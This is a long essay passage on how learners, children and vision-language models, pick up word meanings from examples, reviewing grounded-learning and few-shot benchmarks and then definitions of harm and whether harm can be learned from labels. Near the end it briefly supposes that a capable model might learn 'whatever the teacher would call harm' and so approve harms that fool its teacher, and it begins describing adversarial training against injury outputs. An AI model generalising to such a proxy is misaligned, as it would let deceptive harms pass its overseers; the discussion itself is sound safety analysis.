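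One part of their model turned each frame into a vector, or list of numbers, and had already learned to do so from the child's video without any words. The other part gave every word a vector and averaged these over an utterance. Training then made the vectors of a frame and its own utterance more alike, and made mismatched pairs less alike. The formula is nearly the classifier's. For a frame with vector *v* and its utterance with vector *u*, the model tries to raise

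e^(*v*·*u*/τ) / (sum of e^(*v*·*u*′/τ) over all utterances *u*′ in the batch),

where *v*·*u* measures how alike the vectors are and τ is a scaling number. Other utterances take the place of other labels, so everything people said at other times serves as a source of negative examples.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures. According to Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, it did well on 22 categories from the child's own video and modestly on 64 categories of pictures from elsewhere. They have since trained separate models on recordings from each of three children, over 500 hours in all. Each model learned to connect words with things, and some of what it learned carried over to the other children's videos. The earlier result therefore probably didn't depend on one unusual household.

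It is good evidence that a network can find the referents of common nouns without being told which object in the frame a word refers to. It is weaker evidence about *R*, because the wrong pictures in a test come from randomly chosen other categories, so a model could pass while treating "car" as a word for vehicles. The transcripts also gave the model speech already divided into words, which no infant gets.

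Lake told Scientific American that current models can generalise meaningfully from less input than they get. A larger comparison is less encouraging. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of head-camera video from young children and tested them on single words and grammar, where guessing would score 50 per cent. A model that matched pictures with text, much as Vong's did, scored 53.6 per cent, and one that wrote captions scored 50.5. When trained instead on a similar quantity of captioned photographs, they scored 66.5 and 61.9 per cent respectively.

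The difference is how often the words are about what is in view. Lin and colleagues measured this by comparing true pairs of picture and text with randomly shuffled ones, on a scale where 0 means the true and shuffled pairs are indistinguishable. The captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the infant video 0.012. When the researchers gave half of the photographs the wrong captions, the matching model's score fell only from 66.5 to 64.6. With three quarters wrong it was 61.2, and with all of them wrong it was at chance. A learner can evidently tolerate many irrelevant words, but the infants' recordings had too many for these models.

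Lin and colleagues' test is also harder than Vong's. It includes rare words, adjectives and whole sentences, whereas Vong and colleagues focused on common things that people both saw and talked about, so both results can be right. Children do learn from input like this, and Lin and colleagues suggest that models may need to follow gaze and pointing, connect words with actions, and link speech to things that were in view earlier or will be soon. Engelland relies on much the same cues. The experiment doesn't show whether they would be enough, because neither model could use them.

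### Starting a language model from pictures

Models that learn only from text have plenty of words but no examples of the things they apply to. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, gave some examples to a small language model before it read anything. The model learns by predicting hidden words in sentences. It represents each word, or part of a word, as a vector of 768 numbers, which would normally start out random. Bylinina replaced many of these starting vectors as follows:

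1. For each word, she collected the image regions that people had labelled with it, from datasets containing 563,000 labelled regions in all.
2. An image network that had never been trained on text turned each region into 768 numbers.
3. She averaged the results for all of the word's regions and rescaled them to match the spread of the random vectors.
4. Words with no regions kept their random start, and the model then trained on text alone.

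People had already drawn boxes around the regions and written what was inside, so they had settled which object was meant, whereas Augustine's child had to work that out from his elders' movements. Averaging then gives something like *R*, because differences between individual bananas tend to cancel while their common features remain. Which features count as common depends on which regions the image network already gives similar numbers.

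The model made ten training passes through the text, which was about 10 million words long. Bylinina tried three image networks with three vocabulary sizes and compared each of the nine combinations with a model that started entirely from random vectors. On a test of whether a model scores true statements about the properties of things above false ones, the picture-based start raised accuracy in all nine, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. It brought no stable gain on grammar, where scores rose or fell depending on the random starting weights. Scores on a group of general language tasks also improved in all nine, but that test involves further training, which makes the gain harder to explain.

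She then built a test of visual properties by adapting one on which Lin and colleagues had found no benefit from adding pictures. For example, the model must assign a higher probability to "A cucumber is green" than to "A dune is green". Over 7,416 such items, models that started from pictures scored 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9 points higher than ordinary models in three repetitions. In a breakdown of one repetition, scores on colour improved most, reaching about 64 per cent compared with 60 for the ordinary model.

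If pictures of cucumbers teach the model about cucumbers, words with picture-based vectors should gain more than words without them. After Bylinina adjusted for word frequency, pairs of nouns that both had such vectors gained 1.2 points, and other pairs gained 1.0. Before the adjustment, the gains were about 3 points and 1 point, but that larger gain could be due to frequency, because people mostly label pictures with common words. Among the most frequent nouns, 726 pairs had pictures for both words and only 3 did not. The comparison is also less clear because most of the nouns without pictures contained fragments that had received vectors from other words.

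To separate the effect of pictures from that of word frequency, she made pictures for rarer words that had none. A language model wrote descriptions of scenes, an image generator drew them, and a detector located the objects, which gave 1,155 more words a picture-based start. These words did not reliably improve. In the paper's summary she attributes this to frequency, but her detailed analysis suggests a more basic fault. Each scene had to include about six of the words, and all the images shared the generator's style, so the new vectors were very similar. Their average similarity was 0.71, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.002 for vectors from real photographs. Starting "tungsten" and "garnet" from such similar vectors could hardly help the model tell them apart, so the test provides little evidence on whether pictures caused the original gain.

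Some information from the pictures survives training. The individual vectors end up almost unrelated to their starting values, but words that started close together tend to stay closer than they otherwise would. The final arrangement of the picture-based nouns correlates with the original one at 0.31, compared with 0.10 for a model that never had pictures. A stricter calculation lowers these figures to 0.09 and 0.02.

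Bylinina's method also gave starting vectors to words such as "the", "every" and "three", because they occur in phrases that describe pictures. Wittgenstein thought Augustine had left these kinds of word unexplained. The model became better at predicting them when they were hidden. Its average error, measured as −ln *p* like the classifier's, fell by 0.08, so the probability it gave to the right word rose by about 8 per cent. No standard test showed a clear benefit. Scores on a test about number rose by 6.5 points on average, but they improved in only six of the nine combinations, and Bylinina treats any link with the pictures as speculation.

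## How pretrained models learn a new word from a few examples

Bylinina's small model had seen pictures of cucumbers before it read any text, but nobody then taught it a new word. A *vision-language model*, which takes in pictures and text and replies in text, has usually been trained on far more of both. It can already use "shape", "stripes" and "camel" correctly when someone shows it an unfamiliar object and calls it a "dax". It has to choose the right respect, *R*, from among the many it can name. The examples are only part of its input, so it has to do this without changing its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

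Pretrained models can't show how anyone learns a first word, but they are relevant to one half of the bootstrap argument. If a learner must already know some general terms to understand examples, a learner that knows many thousands of general terms should be good at learning new ones from examples.

### A feathered camel

In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) tested this with the Gavagai Benchmark, named after Quine's example. They used an image generator to make 1,600 pictures of animals with unusual coats. Each picture combines one of eight animal shapes, such as a camel, with one of five textures, such as bird feathers or snake scales, and one of five patterns, such as tiger stripes or no pattern. People checked the pictures and kept 1,103.

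The synthetic part of the benchmark has 1,809 trials. In each, a model sees one positive example, such as a camel with plain feathers, and one to five negative examples. It then separately judges eight new pictures, two of which are positive. If the negatives are a horse and a pig with the same plain feathers, only being a camel distinguishes the positive example. Changing the negatives while keeping the same camel and the same eight pictures tests whether the model can pick out feathers or plainness instead.

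A learner with a fixed sense of similarity should find this hard. Ogata and colleagues tested three image networks that accepted a new picture if it was more similar to the positive example than it was, on average, to the negatives. The networks' *balanced accuracy*, the average of the proportion of positive pictures accepted and the proportion of negative pictures rejected, was about 0.61. A model that rejects everything scores 0.5. The networks did much better when shape was the relevant feature.

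OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.714 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.748 when they had only the examples and their labels. The scores rose to 0.886 and 0.904 in a second version, in which the researchers also told the models that the animals varied in shape, texture and pattern, and that the rule depended on exactly one of these.

Ogata and colleagues take this as a sign that even the best models struggle to work out which features to consider. But the second version told the models both what the three categories were and that only one mattered, and knowing that only one matters changes which answers are correct. The plain feathered horse rules out "feathered", "plain" and "feathered and plain". It leaves "camel", "feathered camel", "plain camel" and "plain feathered camel". If the right answer is "camel", no negative example can exclude the other three, because none of them will be a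 camel. A woolly striped camel with a positive label would exclude them, but the model gets only one positive example.

The two positive test pictures share only their shape with the first camel. A model that infers the narrower rule "feathered camel" will reject both and score 0.5, even though that rule fits every example it has seen. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing this ambiguity.

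In a supplement, Ogata and colleagues tested the two pieces of information separately, but only on six models whose weights anyone can download. They ran the commercial models with just the two original prompts because of the cost. The three largest open models scored as follows:

| What the model was told or asked to do | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma 4 31B | InternVL3.5 38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.551 | 0.605 | 0.584 |
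| One hidden rule explains the labels | 0.590 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| The same, and the rule uses one property | 0.619 | 0.593 | 0.615 |
| One hidden rule, and the three categories, which may combine | 0.628 | 0.656 | 0.601 |
| The three categories, and only one matters | 0.659 | 0.671 | 0.617 |
| The same, with every possible value listed | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.584 |
| Labels only, but propose and eliminate rules in separate steps | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.660 |

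Naming the categories alone helped Gemma, but telling it that only one property mattered made it do worse. Qwen improved with either piece of information and improved most with both. InternVL's results hardly changed with either, and the three smaller models scored between 0.50 and 0.59 whichever they were given. So naming the categories helps some models, even when it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Nobody knows how much of the larger gain for GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon came from the categories.

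Listing the eight animals, five textures and five patterns as possible answers did not consistently improve results further. A model that can already recognise feathers gains little from having "feathers" in the list.

The last row of the table comes from a procedure that gives the model no hint about the categories. In separate requests, the model describes each example, lists ways the examples differ, and proposes up to five rules, such as "the animal is covered in sheep wool". It then checks each rule against every example, keeps the one that fits best, and applies it to the new picture. Qwen and InternVL did better this way than with the category hint. Asking a model to reason through similar steps in a single reply worked less well.

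These two models could evidently find useful categories by themselves once they had to list the differences. They already had the terms but didn't use them well when they went straight from examples to an answer. The procedure may also have steered them towards rules about one feature, which happen to be the kind this test uses.

### Misreading and faulty reasoning

A model may choose the wrong rule because it mistakes feathers for fur, or because it recognizes the feathers but draws the wrong conclusion. To separate these failures, Ogata and colleagues replaced the pictures with correct written descriptions, such as "shape: horse, texture: sheep wool, pattern: plain". The models still had the hint that only one category mattered. The task then only requires eliminating attributes, and a simple program gets every answer right.

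Qwen3-VL 32B scored 0.777 on it, Gemma 4 31B 0.849 and InternVL3.5 38B 0.959. When the models relied on their own descriptions of the pictures, they scored 0.714, 0.719 and 0.681, respectively. All three scored 1.000 when the researchers gave them the rule and correct descriptions.

InternVL therefore had trouble mainly with perception, and Qwen with reasoning. For Gemma, the answer depends on the measure. It lost slightly more to faulty reasoning than to misreading, but correcting its descriptions helped it more than passing its own descriptions to a program that reasons perfectly. Reasoning was the bigger problem for 12 of the 16 open models by the first measure, and for nine by the second.

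Models had particular trouble when they needed to combine negative examples. As a negative example, a plain feathered horse rules out both "feathered" and "plain" as the word's meaning. A striped feathered horse rules out only "feathered", so ruling out "plain" takes another example, such as a plain woolly pig. With correct written descriptions, Gemma scored 0.954 when one example ruled out both meanings and 0.717 when two were needed. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon worked from pictures, and their scores were only 0.022 and 0.004 lower when two were needed.

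Having the relevant general terms is not enough. Qwen was given the names of the categories and a correct description of every animal, and was told that only one category mattered, but it still often chose badly.

### Species without familiar names

The second part of the benchmark uses photographs of 297 species, mostly animals, that biologists have formally described since 2025. A model's training data is unlikely to contain much about them, and the features that distinguish one from its relatives may have no established name. The model is given one labeled picture of the new species and three of related organisms, with no descriptions, and has to pick out other pictures of the new species.

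The more closely the negatives are related to the species, the narrower the meaning the model has to learn. If they come from the same phylum but a different class, the new frog might appear with a turtle and two fish. A model that applies the label to any frog will do well, because the negative test pictures mostly show quite different animals. If the negatives belong to the same genus, the model has to distinguish the species by small differences in shape or markings.

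GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.975 in the first case and 0.757 in the second, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.926 and 0.762. Their averages over five levels of relatedness were 0.862 and 0.852, respectively. Several open models did about as well, including Qwen3-VL 32B at 0.854, although it had scored only 0.551 on the feathered animals when given the labels alone.

This is probably because general resemblance is a better guide here. Two frogs of one species look alike in many ways, whereas the benchmark's artificial animals share a single feature by design. One image network that relied on similarity alone averaged 0.755 on the new species and 0.608 on the artificial animals. Proposing and eliminating rules in separate steps improved the averages of Qwen and Gemma slightly, but it brought no real gain in distinguishing species of the same genus, where a model has to detect the difference before it can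 propose a rule about it.

### Invented names

The examples in the Gavagai Benchmark are labelled only "positive" and "negative", with no new word to learn. This could matter because, for children at least, hearing a name changes which things they group together. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) used names in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. They showed Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a version of Claude a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked what a yellow cube was. In this and two similar tasks, the models went by shape more often than by colour, and this preference was usually stronger with photographs than with written descriptions.

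Word order also mattered in written descriptions. Models relied more on colour if the description gave "color red" before "shape cube", and more on shape if the order was reversed. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a clue to what the speaker considers important, since people tend to mention relevant things first. If so, a description can hint at *R* without stating it. The size and sometimes the direction of these effects varied between models and tasks.

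*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a new name extends. Its Novel Visual References Dataset contains 19,176 pictures based on 90 concepts. Thirty of the concepts are familiar things such as chairs, 30 are combinations such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 resemble nothing that exists. Each concept has an invented name, and image editing alters the object step by step, for example by deforming it, removing parts or changing its texture.

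In one test, a model saw an object captioned with an invented name among other captioned pictures, and then had to caption an altered version of the object. All five models used the invented name least for familiar objects. GPT-4o Mini, for instance, strongly preferred ordinary names to invented ones such as "blomwich" for a chair. The models used invented names most for objects that had no other name.

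Tür and colleagues compare the models' reluctance to rename a chair with mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to avoid a second name for something they can already name. But a model may write "chair" simply because that is the usual caption for a picture of a chair. Children also use mutual exclusivity to work out what a new word refers to, and Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) found in *MEBench* that models did this poorly. The researchers showed models a room containing familiar objects and one strange one, and asked, "Where is the dax?" With two familiar objects present, five of the six models they analysed chose a familiar object more often than the strange one, even when they had recognised the familiar ones correctly. All six improved when the prompt listed the objects, for example as a dog, a cat and a dax. The models' poor performance without such a list makes it less likely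 that the reluctance to rename a chair reflects the same reasoning as a child's, although the models in *MEBench* were older and some often gave no answer.

To compare the models with people, Tür and colleagues showed 30 people an original object next to an altered one and asked whether both could have the invented name, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across the 2,400 ratings they collected, people and models agreed well on which changes mattered. Removing or adding parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, while changing the colour or background made little difference.

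People and the models disagreed about how much change was too much. Halfway through the series of alterations, people's average rating for removed parts and deformed shapes had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. In Kotarbińska's terms, the models had roughly the same *R* as people but accepted a much lower degree of similarity, *D*.

At least some of this is a general tendency to agree. In 30 per cent of cases, Qwen-2 VL still gave a rating of 6 when the researchers showed it two entirely different objects. The researchers also checked 100 of the altered pictures by hand and found 18 faulty. All five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are older than the two commercial models in the Gavagai Benchmark, so newer ones may be more discriminating.

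People also treated familiar and unfamiliar objects differently, which models hardly did. By the end of the series, people rated the wholly new objects about two points lower than the familiar ones. Tür and colleagues link this to the view that people think established kinds have a hidden nature that surface changes don't affect. A simpler explanation is that people know how much chairs vary but have seen only one example of the new object.

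### What the model gets from words

Naming a dimension seems to change how a model represents a picture, as well as what it concludes from it. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) told two models to focus on either shape or colour, then showed them pictures of coloured shapes. For each attribute, such as "red" or "square", they found a direction in the model's internal numbers by taking the average for objects with that attribute and subtracting the average for all objects. The instruction to focus on shape strengthened the parts that represented shape much more than those that represented colour, and the instruction to focus on colour did the opposite. When the researchers removed this effect, the models became less confident in their answers. If the same thing happens with feathered camels, the word "texture" helps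 by strengthening the model's representation of the feathers.

This depends on the model already representing colour and shape separately enough for a word to strengthen one of them. The word selects *R* from what is there. The same is true when models have examples but no hint. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, gave five language models lists of four words from one category, such as sports, and measured how the first three changed the model's representation of the last. If *s* is the average of the four words' vectors, they could predict much of the change as

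change ≈ **A***s*,

where **A** is a fixed matrix that strengthens some features and weakens others. A matrix fitted to the other categories still worked, though less well, for a category they had left out. The models therefore seem to have learned which features lists of words tend to share, much as the toddlers who played with zups and wifs learned to expect names to go with shape. Using the matrix also improved predictions of which words would come next, but only in three of the five models.

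Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that this account does not allow for truly new concepts, because **A***s* only combines features that the model already encodes for the four words. The same limit applies to a method that *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses to teach trained models new nouns. The method adds a vector for the new word and adjusts only that vector, so the word can acquire only a meaning that the rest of the network can use.

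Models also rely on words they already know to understand what to do with the examples. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) includes a prompt for teaching an invented word from ten examples. The prompt first explains in English that the new word stands for a concept, that the examples illustrate it, and that the model should use the word in the same way from then on. Wittgenstein's man with the two nuts had no such explanation. Even the barest prompt in the Gavagai Benchmark uses the words "positive", "negative", "example" and "image".

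Whether models do well or badly, these tests therefore cannot show whether examples are enough to teach a first general term. An infant might succeed where a model fails, since it may have vision better suited to the task and can watch a parent. A closer test would be to remove every colour word from a model's training text and captions, then try to teach it "red" from pictures. If the model succeeded, it would have learned a first colour word without the word "colour", but it would still have had many other general terms to help it.

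## Why harm is hard to define by examples

A model that knows texture is what counts can look for feathers in each picture of a camel. It is less clear what a learner should look for in a case of harm. Suppose a teacher tries to explain the word with four cases, all involving a man called Ben:

- **A slap.** A stranger slaps Ben, and his cheek stings for an hour. The teacher says "harm".
- **An operation.** A surgeon cuts Ben open and removes an infected appendix that would have killed him. He is in pain for a week and then recovers. The teacher says "not harm".
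- **A rescue withheld.** Ben falls into a lake and can't swim. A woman on the jetty has a lifebelt beside her, but she watches him drown. The teacher says "harm".
- **A poisoning.** A cook poisons Ben's soup, and he dies at the table. If the cook had not done it, the butler would have poisoned Ben's coffee, and he would have died just the same. The teacher has not labelled this case yet.

A learner who goes by what she can see will do badly, because the operation involves the most blood but is not harm, and the woman on the jetty does nothing. The learner could instead compare Ben's condition before and after. That fits the first three labels, but it also implies that a nurse harms a dying man by sitting with him while he gets worse. The operation differs from the slap because Ben would have been worse off without the operation. The missing respect *R* therefore seems to be a comparison with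 something that did not happen.

### Two rules that agree on three cases

According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a different rule. They assume a default level of well-being, which can vary with the context. In a simplified wording, an event *strictly harms* a person if it meets three conditions:

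1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
3. The alternative would not have left the person even worse off.

If the default is that Ben is alive and unhurt, the two rules give these answers:

| Case | What would have happened otherwise | Counterfactual account | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|
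| Slap | Ben is unhurt | Harm | Harm |
| Operation | Ben dies | Not harm | Not harm |
| Rescue withheld | Ben lives | Harm | Harm |
| Poisoning | Ben dies from the coffee | Not harm | Harm |

The rules give different results for the poisoning because of what "caused" means in the second condition. To test whether the cook caused Ben's death, Beckers and colleagues would imagine the soup without poison but may keep other facts unchanged. One such fact is that the butler did not poison the coffee. If that fact is kept, Ben lives, so the cook caused his death. Under the counterfactual account, the butler would poison the coffee if the cook had not poisoned the soup, so Ben would be no better off.

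Under the third condition, the operation isn't strict harm, because Ben would actually have died without it. It did leave him worse off than he might have been, since he would have had no wound if the surgeon had not operated and the appendix had somehow not killed him.

Most people would say that the cook harmed Ben. In a similar case that the philosopher Ben Bradley used against the counterfactual account, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Once the teacher labels the poisoning "harm", the learner can reject the counterfactual account, which she could not do after the first three cases. But to use the example, she has to know about the butler, even though he did nothing.

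### Golf clubs, tips and defaults

The counterfactual account also has trouble with omissions. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, which sounds wrong. Beckers and colleagues avoid this by taking Robin's default to be having no new clubs. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received clubs every season, the default would be getting new clubs, and Batman would have harmed him by keeping them.

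They make the same point about a customer who leaves no tip. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The events and the money can be the same in both cases, so a film of the customer walking out would not show the learner whether to call it harm. She could find out by watching many other customers, but she would then be learning the local tipping custom as well as the meaning of "harm".

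Richens and colleagues use a default *action* instead of a default level of well-being. In their basic definition, the harm an action does is the average of

max(0, *U*\* − *U*),

where *U* is how well off the person actually is and *U*\* is how well off they would have been if the agent had taken the default action. The average covers the different ways things might then have gone. On this definition, the woman on the jetty harms Ben if the default is to throw the lifebelt, but not if the default is to walk on. To choose between these, the teacher needs a view about what people owe to a drowning man.

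To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues use a second version of the definition, which looks at only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. It can count the cook's direct effect on Ben and ignore his effect on the butler. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives people too much freedom to get the answer they want. They also describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the definition implies that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues could avoid this result by making "no treatment" the default, but the definition doesn't require this. They say that the rule proposed by Beckers and colleagues counts harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for all but simple models.

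Under both proposals, a learner needs a causal model to work out what would have happened and a default to compare it with. No single observed case shows her either one.

### What a record of outcomes leaves out

Many labelled cases may not show the comparison either. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under both treatments, 80 per cent of patients survive.

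The first treatment never harms anyone, since every patient who dies would have died without it. The second kills 20 per cent of patients, and half of those, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have recovered untreated. A learner with perfect records of who took which treatment and who survived would see identical results for the two. Even if she knew that the second treatment sometimes kills, she could not tell from a dead patient's record whether he would have lived without it.

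A teacher could include this information in the labels by penalising deaths after the second drug more heavily, but Richens and colleagues prove that this doesn't work in general. For any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the observed outcome, the world could change so that maximising the score leads to needless harm, provided that people care enough about outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the default action. Suppose the manufacturer swaps the effects of the two drugs. Both still save 80 per cent of patients, but a program that uses the old penalties will go on choosing the first drug, which is now the one that kills people.

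This result is strong for fixed scores but weaker for learning the word "harm". If people who understood the change kept labelling deaths, a program could learn from the new labels. It could also learn how the drugs work and apply the old definition to them. *R* would then come from the program's causal model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise defines the harm an agent expects from a decision relative to the agent's own internal model, so two agents with the same definition of harm could expect different amounts of harm from the same decision.

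### Whether harms have anything else in common

Both definitions of harm also rely on the idea of being better or worse off. A bruise, a false rumour and a lost pension all make people worse off, but they don't look alike. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that this may be true of evaluative terms in general. The things we call "cruel", for example, may share nothing that anyone could describe in non-evaluative words. Philosophers call such a term *shapeless*. McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ only in cruelty. But he thought that someone who did not share, or at least understand, the concern behind the word might be unable to see why cruel acts belong together. He drew on Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule.

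If McDowell is right, a learner who can describe cases only in non-evaluative terms could memorise the labels, but no rule she could express, short of an endless list, would classify new cases correctly. She would be like the learner who treats all 256 concepts alike. To do better, she would need something like human concerns, which would make a rumour and a bruise seem similar to her.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that people learn evaluative terms from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. A finite learner can do this only if there is a pattern to pick up. Someone learning the word "cruel", for example, has to recognise cruelty by the other features of what she sees, so the pattern can't simply be that all the acts are cruel. The acts must also have something non-evaluative in common, even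 if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

The reply seems to show that "cruel" is not like a random list. Human brains are finite, and they sort new cases, so there must be some finite account of how they do it. But that account could describe the people rather than the acts. Cruel acts may share only the reaction they produce in people with our needs and upbringing. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would then be right that there is a pattern, and McDowell would be right that a learner could not find it by studying the acts alone.

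Their reply gives some reason to hope that a network can learn what harm is from labelled examples, since it can learn patterns that its designers can't describe. But McDowell's argument suggests that if the network has picked up features that merely accompany harm in its examples, it may do well on familiar kinds of harm and badly on a new kind that any person would recognise.

### When the labels disagree

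Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument depends on people agreeing about new cases, but people agree less about how to apply some evaluative terms than about how to apply "red". In 2021 Deepak Kumar and colleagues published a survey of 17,280 people, who judged whether comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan were toxic. Young adults, people who identified as LGBTQ+ and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. The researchers also found that adjusting a standard toxicity classifier to individual raters improved its accuracy by 86 per cent on average.

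"Toxic" is narrower than "harmful", but the result is relevant to both words. If the raters had disagreed only because some were careless, there would have been little to learn by adjusting for each rater. Many raters seem to have followed their own rules fairly consistently. A learner who takes the majority's label for each comment will learn how the majority uses the word and will treat everyone else's usage as error.

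There can be one meaning of "harm" to learn even if people disagree about some cases, because they could share a rule but hold different beliefs about the facts. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, and injures its owner, Bob. The manufacturer says the car could only have hit the fence or the stationary vehicle ahead, so strictly speaking it did not harm Bob. Bob says the car could also have alerted him, and he would have swerved past safely. They disagree about what was possible, and evidence about Bob's driving could settle the dispute.

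People could also share *R* but differ over *D*, and so disagree about how bad a comment has to be to count as harmful. Or they could start from different defaults. Beckers and colleagues suggest that this happens when people disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending the patient's life. It is harder to say that these people share one term, because no further facts about the patient would resolve their disagreement. Bradley went further and concluded that "the notion of harm is a Frankensteinian jumble", which philosophers should replace with better-defined notions. If he is right, the labels reflect several different meanings of "harm", and no single rule will fit them all, however many labels are collected.

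### Young's impossibility claim

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that nobody can completely specify harm for a system if something outside the specification determines what harm is. This applies to nearly every case that matters, but not to a game whose rulebook defines "harm" as the loss of a point, because that rulebook cannot be wrong about what harm is.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, puts the claim in the language of information theory. Let *O* be the truth about harm, and let *S* be the specification that a system has. The *entropy* H(*O*) is the amount of uncertainty about *O*, measured in bits, and the *mutual information* I(*O*; *S*) is how much of that uncertainty *S* removes. Young's theorem is that whenever H(*O*) is greater than zero,

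I(*O*; *S*) < H(*O*).

Young argues that this is true however much data the system has and however good its learning algorithm is, because *O* is external and the *data processing inequality* applies. The inequality is a standard theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source.

These grounds are not enough. The data processing inequality shows that I(*O*; *S*) can't be *more* than H(*O*), but it allows the two to be equal. By definition,

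I(*O*; *S*) = H(*O*) − H(*O* | *S*),

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once *S* is known. The theorem therefore holds only if some uncertainty always remains, and being external does not guarantee that. Suppose a teacher secretly picks one of the 256 concepts at random and labels all eight kinds of object. The concept is external to the learner, who starts with 8 bits of uncertainty. After eight labels she has none.

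Young could add the premise that some uncertainty about harm always remains. This is plausible, since a specification that uses only medical records doesn't determine which deaths after the second treatment were harms. But the premise doesn't imply that harm can't be learned. Suppose that half of all cases are harmful and a learner correctly labels 99 per cent of each kind. Her labels then provide about 0.92 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about whether a case is harmful. She satisfies Young's inequality, yet by ordinary standards she knows the word well. People's use of "red" is also incomplete, because they hesitate over shades near orange.

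The mistakes behind the missing 0.08 bits could be deadly if the 1% of cases she gets wrong include every poisoning. The measure does not distinguish these mistakes from mistakes about stubbed toes, so it is a poor guide to safety whether the score is high or low.

Young proposes estimating the entropy of harm from how much people disagree about ethical cases. This would mix disagreement between raters with inconsistency in each rater's own answers. If six out of ten raters call a case harmful, the entropy of a randomly chosen rater's label is about 0.97 bits. If each rater always gives the same answer about the case, that entropy falls to zero once the learner knows whose label she has to predict.

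### LaCroix: telling instead of showing

A teacher who labels a poisoning as harm could also explain the label in words. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that AI systems can't reliably share people's values in complex situations unless the two can communicate in language. He does not claim that language is enough.

LaCroix's first argument comes from economics, where a *principal* appoints an *agent* to act on their behalf. If the principal knew everything the agent knew, the principal could write a contract that made the agent do the right thing, even if the agent had other aims. Things can also go wrong even when their aims are identical. Suppose that both win a prize if the agent guesses a number the principal has chosen. The agent will probably guess wrong. He concludes that the basic problem is missing information.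 More complex information requires a richer means of conveying it, and language can combine words into messages as specific as anyone needs.

Second, he argues that objectives which programmers fix in advance are too rigid. A system could instead try to infer people's objectives from what they do, but many objectives would explain the same behaviour, and people don't always act in the best way to get what they want. Asking people is also much faster, which matters when a mistake would be serious.

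These arguments show that a system needs some source of information about what people value, and that examples alone are a poor one. They do not quite show that the source must be language, because labels and corrections also carry information. LaCroix's comparison of language with watching people mainly shows that language is quicker and more precise. He allows for this by offering a weaker conclusion, that language is highly valuable for aligning values.

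The weaker conclusion fits the case of the cook. When the teacher labels the case "harm", he rules out the counterfactual account but leaves the learner to work out why. If he adds, "It makes no difference that someone else would have killed him", he tells her what to ignore in every case of this kind. But this sentence helps only a learner who can already think about what would have happened, and she would need some idea of being better or worse off before he could explain what harm is. LaCroix doubts that the language models of 2024 understood anything they produced, although he thinks a merely functional understanding might be enough for some purposes.

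## What systems trained on labelled harm have learned

People interested in AI safety have long suspected that a model given only a few labelled cases of "harm" would learn the wrong concept, even if it had been trained on a large part of the internet. Such a model has already learned a good deal about injury, death and loss, so the labels would only have to show which of these people have in mind. But "harm" overlaps with many other concepts, and ten labelled cases could fit "blood", "crime" or "whatever people describe in an alarmed tone" just as well.

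A very capable learner might even find a rule that fits the labels better than "harm" does. A teacher wrote the labels, so "whatever the teacher would call harm" fits all of them, including his mistakes. The difference between the two rules matters when somebody fools the teacher. If the cook had used a poison that made Ben's death look natural, the teacher would have written "not harm", and a learner following the second rule would have done the same.

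### An attempt to teach "injury"

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research started with a narrower term, "injury". In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a system that could continue a story without adding an injury. One language model took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A classifier then rejected the fourth sentence if it seemed to add an injury.

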